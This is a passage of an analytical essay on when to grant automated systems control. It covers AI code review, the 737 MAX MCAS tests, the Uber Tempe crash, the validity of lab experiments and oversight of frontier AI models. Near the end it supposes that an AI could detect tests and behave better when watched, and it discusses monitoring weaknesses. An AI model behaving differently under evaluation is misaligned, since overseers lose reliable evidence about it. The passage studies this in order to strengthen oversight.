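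The revert rate is a much weaker measure of faults that nobody notices. If 4 in every 100 merged changes contain a serious fault, and developers discover and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If faults then double to 8 in 100 but developers discover and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, while the faults left in the product rise from 2 to 6 per 100 changes. Developers could plausibly discover a smaller share of faults with fewer people reading the code, and a security flaw might stay hidden for years.

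Developers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. After adjusting for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired new AI code or old problems that developers now had time for. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the AI-written change.

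Even if the company reverts the same share of changes, merging three times as many means it has to undo three times as many, and its customers may notice three times as many problems. To find out whether the missing reviews mattered, the company could ask experienced engineers to examine a random sample of the unreviewed changes and count the faults.

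## Accident investigations and what the tests left out

After a serious accident, investigators can compare how people responded to an automated system's failure with how its designers expected them to respond. The Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case because Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator before airlines flew the aircraft. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes Boeing's test and what it omitted.

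### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air) was already high. If this angle becomes too high, the aircraft stalls, meaning the wings lose much of their lift.

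MCAS activated when pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and either of two sensors showed an angle above a set threshold. It then moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose, and moved it back once the angle fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. To stop it completely, they had to use two cutout switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

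Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had therefore given MCAS standing permission to act. One faulty sensor was enough to activate it. The pilots made no handover decision and could only take back control after the software had acted.

### The simulator test

Boeing had to assess how dangerous it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. In an engineering simulator, it moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots could see a wheel beside them turn with the stabiliser, feel the control column become heavier and see the nose drop. The tests took place in 2016 with Boeing test pilots, according to Aerospace America's *Testing must gauge pilot responses to flight deck alerts* (2019).

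Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to know how pilots would respond to the stabilizer movement, whatever had caused it. One test could then cover every possible cause, but the cause can also affect what else happens in the cockpit. On the accident flights, a sensor's false high angle-of-attack reading triggered both MCAS and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Other alerts warned that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

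None of these warnings appeared in the simulator, because Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure. The stick shaker was also misleading, since pilots normally lower the nose in response to a stall warning, and these pilots had to stop it from dropping. The test showed at most that pilots could handle a moving stabiliser when nothing else seemed to be wrong.

A hospital could make the same mistake by testing whether pharmacists notice one altered dose in an otherwise normal record. If the likely cause of a wrong dose is a database failure, the pharmacists might also face missing histories and several unrelated warnings.

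### Four assumptions and a "major" hazard

The NTSB lists four of the assumptions about pilots that Boeing used, based on FAA guidance:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not require exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to reduce the extra force on the controls, for example by readjusting the stabiliser.
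- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for dealing with the failure.

Boeing concluded that pilots would notice the stabiliser moving and could return to level flight. It also concluded that if the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. Boeing therefore rated unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, above "minor" but below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". When Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in March 2016, pilots assessed the hazard again in a simulator and the rating stayed the same.

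The hazard rating determines how much protection a design needs. Under the rule explained in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe must be at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The standard for a major hazard is much weaker. Boeing was therefore relying on the pilots' expected response as part of the protection against a faulty sensor. If it had assumed that some crews would respond too late, it would have struggled to justify software that one sensor could trigger.

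### Three flights with the same fault

The NTSB compared the assumptions with the two flights that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had a different crew. The stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts came on during all three.

| Flight | How the crew dealt with the stabiliser | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
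| Lion Air 610 | Countered more than 20 movements over about six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | Countered two movements, the first only partly, then apparently used the cutout switches but later reversed them | Crashed |

As assumed, all three crews readjusted the stabiliser, but none immediately treated the problem as a runaway stabiliser. Even the crew that landed used the cutout switches only after several movements, and it worked through three checklists, two of which concerned the airspeed and altitude readings. MCAS may also have confused pilots by moving the stabiliser for about ten seconds and then stopping, whereas Boeing expected them to recognise a continuous movement.

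Before the Ethiopian flight, the FAA had ordered that the flight manual describe the effects of a false sensor reading and instruct pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but this was not enough to save the aircraft. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before the crash, they apparently restored electric power to the stabiliser, and MCAS soon moved it again.

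### What the FAA has changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first three were to make Boeing reassess the MAX, accounting for every alert that might accompany a fault, to make manufacturers of other airliners do the same, and to notify foreign regulators of the problem. The next two were to develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into the rules. The last two were to set standards for systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require those systems. Indonesia's investigators repeated all seven in their final report on the Lion Air crash (Sumwalt, 2019, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*).

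Congress responded in December 2020 with a law, *Pilot training requirements* in the U.S. Code, that will require manufacturers to base their assumptions about pilots' response times on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The requirement begins only after the FAA issues separate regulations. The agency was still at an early stage in February 2021, when FAA (2021) listed a project to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts.

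In December 2021, the FAA began requiring the boards that set training standards for new airliners to include airline pilots with varying levels of experience, FlightGlobal reported. The change should make the boards more representative of the people who will fly the aircraft, but it does not determine who takes part in a manufacturer's hazard tests.

The most relevant change came in August 2024, when the FAA replaced its 1988 guidance on safety assessments. If a design depends on pilots' actions, the manufacturer should now verify that pilots will recognise the alerts and can reasonably be expected to act successfully and in time. It should also consider what would happen if pilots responded late or not at all, and how several simultaneous failures might affect them.

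A manufacturer that followed this guidance would probably have noticed what was missing from the MAX test. But the guidance is voluntary, and specialists may judge how pilots are likely to respond without a simulator test unless the situation is complex. If they consider the alerts recognisable and the workload reasonable, the manufacturer may still assume that pilots will respond correctly. The FAA considers it currently infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so a safety assessment can include a failure rate for a sensor but assume that the pilots will always respond correctly.

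Industry has worked on some of the missing methods. In December 2024, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) published a method for predicting crew errors. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) explains how to choose representative pilots for tests. The choice of pilots matters because Boeing's test pilots may have been better at diagnosing faults than an average airline crew.

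In October 2026, the FAA certified the MAX 10, the first airliner approved under the full requirements of the 2020 law (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Its approval set deadlines for changes to other MAX aircraft. New aircraft must have them from October 2027, and existing aircraft by October 2029. The changes include a system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. They should make the aircraft safer even if nobody gets better at predicting how pilots will respond.

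### A lone monitor in Tempe

Pilots have many tasks besides watching for software faults, but Uber employed people in Tempe, Arizona, mainly to monitor its self-driving test cars and take over when necessary. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the system and its operator failed to prevent the crash.

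The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifications such as vehicle and bicycle, and ignored her previous path after each switch. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second, partly so that the operator could take over. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements.

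The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with about one second left. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The operator had completed the test route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber had put two people in each car but later removed the second. It filmed the operators and banned phone use, but it rarely checked the videos and could not document how often it had done so.

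The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed three contributing factors at Uber, which were poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to address automation complacency. The NTSB's chairman emphasised the company's role, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

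The NTSB treated the removal of the second operator as the loss of a safeguard. In Skitka's laboratory experiment, however, pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone. Both could be right, because a second person may not help much in spotting a rare mistake but does make an operator less likely to watch television on her phone. An experimenter would normally take the phone away, so a laboratory study could easily miss this benefit.

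The NTSB also described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. That fits the laboratory studies, but drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones, so one crash cannot show whether the system's earlier performance made her less attentive. Uber could have gotten better evidence from its videos by comparing how often operators looked away in their first week and after several months, and with one or two people in the car.

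Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with the Volvo's emergency braking active. It also put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### How often people cope

Accident reports can show that a test left something out, but not how often people cope with a failure, because successes seldom prompt an investigation. A speaker in SETP's *Pilot Intervention Rating Scale*, a talk for test pilots, complained that safety reporting systems "always focus on pilot error". The NTSB's account of the MAX includes a crew that coped, but their flight drew attention because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. If engineers had fixed the fault before then, the crew's success might have left little trace outside the maintenance records.

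One of the three known crews landed safely, but the success rate among all crews that faced the fault may have been higher. If another 17 crews had landed safely after the same fault and their flights had never been investigated, the rate would have been 18 out of 20, or 90%.

Even so, the crashes are strong evidence against the assumption that pilots would almost always cope. If only one crew in 1,000 failed, two crashes would imply roughly 2,000 such faults. The FAA certified the MAX only in 2017, and it is hard to believe that 2,000 crews had flown with false stall warnings without anyone noticing a pattern. The failure rate was probably far higher than one in 1,000, but nobody can say whether it was closer to one in ten or two in three.

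A more realistic simulator test, with the right alerts, might still have missed the problem if it had involved only a few crews. If one crew in ten would fail, all five crews in a test would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59).

The Tempe figures have a similar problem. Uber's cars had travelled the test route about 50,000 times, but on most of those trips the operator probably had no serious mistake to correct. To measure how well operators coped, Uber would have had to count the times the system failed and the operator needed to intervene. If operators had missed only the one that led to the crash, their failure rate would have been 1% if there were 100 such failures and 25% if there were four.

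Counting all the crashes involving Uber's cars in Tempe would not solve this, because the count would still leave out the times an operator braked early enough. The fatal collision was far from the first of those crashes, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Records of ordinary work, such as the air traffic alerts that Wickens and colleagues studied, include successful responses but can miss rare disasters.

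### Judging the tests in hindsight

A fair judgement of safety testing depends on what people knew at the time, because a missing test looks obvious once they know how an accident happened. Before the 737 MAX crashes, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor was one of many possible failures, and Boeing could not have simulated every combination of them.

The general problem was well known. In 1996, an FAA team warned that the many alerts produced by one major failure could make it hard for pilots to identify the cause. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found that the available methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. After Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, French investigators concluded that a succession of failure messages had not helped the crew realise that the airspeed sensors were blocked.

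This history shows that testing pilots with several alerts at once was a reasonable precaution even before the crashes, though it does not prove that Boeing should have foreseen the exact combination of alerts on the accident flights. The case against Uber is stronger because it used a system that could not anticipate pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, even though it trained its operators to expect them and some operators had already encountered them.

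Hindsight can also make the accident pilots look careless, because readers know from the start that the pilots needed the cutout switches. The NTSB's chairman stressed that its report did not analyse those pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

Many tests probably leave out something important that no accident ever reveals. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, so the MAX crashes alone cannot show how often those assumptions lead to crashes. The NTSB's recommended reassessments of other airliners would provide better evidence, because they would include aircraft whose tests had the same weakness but that had never crashed because of it.

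## From a laboratory result to a decision to grant control

Boeing relied on simulator tests when it let software move the stabiliser on airliners. A hospital makes a similar inference if it tests pharmacists for an afternoon and then lets an AI system renew prescriptions for years. Economists have long argued about when laboratory results apply elsewhere. Most of the experiments they discuss concern generosity and trust between people, but much of the reasoning also applies to handover.

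### The dispute over laboratory evidence

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) argue that five things besides money affect what people do in experiments: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. All five can differ outside the laboratory. In their model, people weigh money against moral concerns, and scrutiny gives those concerns more weight. Participants who know a researcher is watching should therefore behave better than usual.

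Their best evidence comes from dealers in sports cards. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, although nothing obliged them to. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. There, price had little relationship to quality when dealers thought a buyer could not have the card graded or was unlikely to return. Dealers who had declined to join the laboratory study seemed less generous at the show than those who took part, but there were too few of them to be sure.

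Checking an AI's work also takes effort and looks responsible, so participants may check more carefully when they know someone is counting their mistakes. If so, experiments understate automation bias. But Levitt and List also quote a 1962 observation that participants assume an experimenter's requests have a legitimate purpose. If participants extend that assumption to the AI the experimenter gives them, they may trust it more than software their employer bought. Volunteers for a study of AI may also like AI more than their colleagues do.

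The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2010 that these differences matter less than Levitt and List suggested, and that researchers can remove most of them when necessary. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) report in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* that he found no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to apply to it. Al-Ubaydli and List responded in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* that strong conclusions would require more field experiments connecting the laboratory to the settings of interest.

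Computer-aided detection is a problem for Camerer's claim, because large studies did not find the improvement that an experiment with radiologists and real mammograms had suggested. He could answer that the experiment did not mirror screening, since a quarter of the women in its test set had cancer. That is a fair answer, but it means that an experiment can look realistic and still differ from the workplace in a way that matters.

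Camerer also argued that many experiments need not predict behaviour in any particular place, because they aim to discover general principles. The psychologist Douglas Mook had similarly argued in 1983 that an experiment can test a theory's predictions about the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does. For example, Skitka's students followed wrong instructions while the correct readings were on the same screen. This refutes the claim that displaying the correct information is enough to prevent commission errors, whether or not pilots err as often as students.

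This defence fails when researchers use an experiment to say how serious a practical problem is. *Unjustified Generalization* makes this point about research on stereotype threat, the idea that people do worse on a test when reminded of a negative stereotype about their group. The effects seem to shrink as the experiments become more like real high-stakes tests. A handover paper that opens by discussing patients and pilots makes a claim about them, even if its participants answered trivia questions.

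List himself now defends the laboratory against colleagues who would abandon it. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, attributes the gap between a laboratory result and ordinary behaviour to four differences, which add up to the total:

laboratory effect − effect in ordinary work = difference due to population + environment + awareness of being studied + choosing to take part

Recruiting pharmacists instead of students removes the first difference, and giving them their usual work removes the second. Only an experiment that participants do not know about removes the other two. The formula shows where a gap may arise but does not give its size, so it cannot correct a laboratory result by itself.

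List argues that the laboratory gives researchers control they lack in the field. An experimenter can give every participant the same wrong advice at a chosen rate, whereas researchers in Allegheny had to wait for a software fault. But control can create its own problems. List describes professional bidders who avoided overpaying in their usual kind of auction but overpaid in an unfamiliar laboratory version. Professionals who do badly on an artificial task may likewise do better in their own jobs.

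List responds to the objection that unannounced experiments are unethical by arguing that organisations already impose untested changes on people without their consent, so it is better to test the changes first. This argument is persuasive when a hospital wants to compare two warning screens, either of which it might have introduced anyway. It does not justify secretly giving pharmacists dangerous advice, because no hospital would otherwise do that.

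### Reweighting a laboratory result

If a laboratory sample differs from a workplace only in its mix of people or cases, researchers can correct for the difference. They measure the rate for each type in the laboratory, multiply it by that type's share in the workplace, and add the results:

expected workplace rate = sum over types of (laboratory rate for the type × the type's share in the workplace)

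Suppose novices follow wrong advice 40% of the time and experienced users 20%.

| | Follow wrong advice | Share of laboratory sample | Share of workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Experienced users | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Overall rate | | 36% | 22% |

The laboratory mistake rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, and the expected workplace rate is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22%. A manager who used the laboratory figure unadjusted would overestimate the expected workplace rate by 14 percentage points.

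The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the experiment had 100 participants and each saw one piece of wrong advice, the 36% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. The 22% depends mostly on the 20 experienced participants, so its margin would be about 16 points. Recruiting more experienced users would reduce that margin.

A more serious difficulty is that people of the same type may behave differently in different places. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this with 680 studies from two large projects that repeated the same psychology experiments in laboratories around the world. They used the results at one site to predict those at another, adjusting for participants' characteristics, such as age, sex, education, income and politics. The results fell outside the predicted ranges too often, even though the laboratories were all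 trying to follow the same procedure.

Jin and colleagues put the unexplained and measured differences on a standard scale and found that the unexplained ones were often no larger. That could help researchers choose realistic margins of error. But Jin and colleagues warn against relying on this pattern when participants come from a different group, for example middle-aged people instead of university students. Moving from a laboratory to a hospital changes much more than who takes part.

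### When there is no rate to reweight

Reweighting needs a laboratory rate for every type that matters in the workplace. If nobody in the laboratory worked under a quota or used the system for months, there is no rate to weight for workers who do.

Suppose 60% of decisions in the workplace happen under a quota. The reweighted rate of 22% then applies at best to the other 40%, which contributes about 9 percentage points to the overall rate. The laboratory results are compatible with people following none of the wrong advice under a quota or all of it, so the overall rate could be anything from 9% to 69%. The manager can narrow the range to between 22% and 34% by assuming, without support from the laboratory results, that a quota never makes people more careful and raises the rate by at most 20 points.

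Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, developed a way to calculate such ranges. In one example, they use experiments on small loans in six countries to predict the effect in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The loans differed in interest rate, size and promotion, and the model has nine terms for features of the setting. Six countries provide at most five independent comparisons, which is too few to determine all nine terms. More borrowers in the same countries would make each country's result more precise but not add a comparison.

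The same problem arises with two handover studies. Suppose students in a single session follow 30% of wrong advice, while staff with a quota and months of experience follow 42%. Even if the quota and long use are the only relevant differences and their effects add up, we can infer only that the two effects total 12 points. We can't work out exactly how often staff with months of experience but no quota would follow wrong advice. If neither effect can exceed 10 points in either direction, long use must add between 2 and 10 points, so that rate would be between 32% and 40%, and testing more students in the same way would not narrow the range.

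Researchers cannot estimate the effect of long use by extending a trend from a short session. In the study by Chiatti and colleagues, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive video, even after they adjusted for trust. From the first video to the seventh, that would multiply the odds by about 3.3. If the trend continued for 100 videos, it would multiply them by more than 300 million. The trend must slow down or reverse at some point, but researchers cannot tell when from only seven videos.

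### Predicting only the direction

Kessler and Vesterlund argue that most laboratory studies need to predict only the direction of an effect, not its size. This requirement is much weaker, because conditions outside the laboratory may enlarge or shrink the effect as long as they do not reverse it. Levitt and List also think the direction of an effect is likely to carry over even when its size does not.

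The direction of an effect can still reverse, as the effect of payment on reliance did from one experiment to another. Researchers can predict the direction more credibly if they deliberately vary the participants and conditions. Suppose they test whether a warning screen reduces commission errors among students, nurses, pharmacists, and pharmacists under time pressure. If it does so in all four groups, and its effect in the workplace lies between the smallest and largest of those four effects, then it also reduces these errors in the workplace.

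The evidence may be strong in only some of the groups. To test whether an effect has the predicted direction in at least *r* of *K* groups, researchers can multiply the *r*th smallest p-value by *K* − *r* + 1. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.20, the result is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 for at least three groups and 0.20 for all four, so only the claim about at least three groups meets the usual threshold of 0.05.

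The calculation assumes that the workplace falls within the tested range and can't be used to check this. All four groups might read the warning carefully during a single session, while staff who had seen it every day for a year might dismiss it. Even if the direction of the effect is correct, the hospital still needs to know the rate of mistakes before handing over control.

### No failures in 300 trials

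Whether a system should be allowed to act alone also depends on how often it fails. A system that makes no serious mistake in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%, since a system with that rate would complete 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, 1% is therefore about the highest plausible rate. For any large number of trials without a failure, the highest plausible rate is about three divided by the number of trials.

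| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 100,000 decisions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

This arithmetic assumes that the trials resemble the cases the system will face. If the system fails only with an unusual kind of patient who accounts for one case in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly chosen cases will include no such patient. If researchers choose trials for convenience, they may not include such a patient however many trials they run.

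Measuring the people who check the system is harder still, because their miss rate can be measured only on decisions that contain errors. If reviewers catch all ten errors in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Multiplying this by the system's highest plausible failure rate of 1% gives an upper limit of about 0.26% of decisions being uncaught errors, but this limit is valid only if reviewers miss the system's real errors no more often than the test errors. They may miss real errors more often, because the few mistakes an AI still makes may be the convincing ones.

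### What changes with more capable systems

A participant who hands over one question can answer the next one herself, but a standing permission may be hard to withdraw once an employer has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of working and saving £10,000 a month, and a 20% chance of failing and costing £30,000 a month. A five-year permission that nobody can withdraw is worth £120,000 on average. If the employer can recognise failure after one month and stop, the same permission is worth £474,000 on average.

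The evidence needed to grant control depends on how easily people can reverse the decision and whether they will notice that something is wrong. A permission that the employer could withdraw at any time is effectively irreversible if errors stay hidden, or if a single action taken under it has consequences that nobody can undo.

Capable AI systems may make errors that their reviewers cannot recognise. In most experiments, researchers know the right answer and can count how often participants miss a mistake. When an AI writes a program that no available expert fully understands, they cannot count the misses. Researchers can still insert errors, but only of kinds they know how to create, and a reviewer who catches all of these might still miss the AI's subtle errors.

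AI systems also change quickly. *Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a finding still holds at a later time, and argues that findings about fast-changing subjects can become a large source of error. Part of the Norwegian colonoscopy trial took two years. A company that began a study of that length today would probably replace its AI model before the results arrived. Findings about people, such as their tendency to miss rare problems, should stay valid longer than findings about a particular model's failure rate.

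An AI system may also detect that it is in a test and behave differently. Levitt and List contrasted people with uranium, which decays the same way whether or not anyone is watching. A capable AI may be like people in this respect. If it makes fewer mistakes when it detects a test, participants may hand over more control than they should. Running more trials would not help, because they would have the same bias.

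### Two judgements from late 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. The wait postpones a handover, and Amodei described it as an experiment. He gave better security and alignment as the reasons for a separate delay in training the next model.

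Handover experiments don't measure how long people need to discover a new model's faults, so they offer little help in choosing the length of such a wait. The 14 days therefore seem to be based more on judgement than on measurement. If a serious fault came to light on average once in 60 days of testing, a 14-day wait would have about a 21% chance of revealing it. More intensive testing would improve those odds, but only for faults that the testers could recognise.

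METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. METR relied less on safeguards or alignment training, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

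METR's main reason concerned the models' capabilities, but it also considered oversight. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Such examples come from the organisation itself, so they are more relevant than a laboratory study of students. But they cannot show how often staff would catch a serious error, and monitoring may depend on software as well as people.

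An argument based on limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. If Anthropic wants to make the same claim about later models, it will need better evidence about its safeguards, including the people who check the models' work.

### Designs that narrow the gaps

An organisation can run an AI system beside its staff without giving it any authority. Doing so shows how often the system fails on real cases and may reveal that it needs adjusting, as happened with Google's mammography system.

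The main burden is expert time. If the AI and staff disagree on 3% of 10,000 prescription renewals, experts have 300 cases to examine. They should also examine a sample of the cases where the AI and staff agree, since both may be wrong. The design can't measure handover, because staff do not rely on the AI's decisions. It also works poorly for agents that take many steps. If an agent would have sent an email that a person did not send, nobody knows what reply the agent would have received or what it would have done next.

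Staged permissions, like those in Utah, give the system more authority as evidence accumulates. They limit the damage from an early mistake, but the first stages can be too short to reveal rare serious errors. If 250 reviewed renewals contain no serious error, the serious error rate could still be 1.2%. How carefully doctors review every renewal in the first stage is also weak evidence of how carefully they will review a small sample a year later.

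Two changes would make staged permissions more informative. The organisation could decide in advance which results would return the system to an earlier stage, before the system produces savings that people want to keep. It could also choose at random which pharmacies move to the next stage first, and compare them with pharmacies that are still waiting. The second change causes some delay and needs enough pharmacies for a fair comparison.

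Planted errors measure what reviewers catch during ordinary work, as the known cancers placed among real mammograms did. Suppose a pharmacy handles 10,000 renewals a month and, to keep errors rare, plants one error in every 1,000. If staff miss about 30% of them, the pharmacy will need about 81 planted errors, or about eight months of renewals, to estimate the miss rate to within 10 percentage points.

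Planted errors must never reach a patient, so the ethical limit on stakes still applies to this design. The pharmacy should also reproduce whatever else would accompany a real fault. Boeing's test, for example, left out the cockpit warnings. Staff who know about planted errors may check more carefully. That would distort a temporary study, but if the pharmacy keeps planting errors indefinitely, the extra care becomes part of its normal work.

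Researchers can find out whether professionals' checking gets worse by following them for months, but this also requires many errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, they would need about 290 planted errors at the start and another 290 at the end. Ten pharmacies of the same size would take about three months to collect each set, or longer if some pharmacists were much better than others at catching errors. The researchers would also have to keep track of people who stopped using the AI or left their jobs.

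By then, the pharmacies might have a new model. They could give the same staff a short laboratory test with each model and check whether the test results predict how many planted errors the staff catch at work. If the test predicted well for several models in a row, the pharmacies would have some reason to rely on it for the next one while they waited for the slower workplace results.
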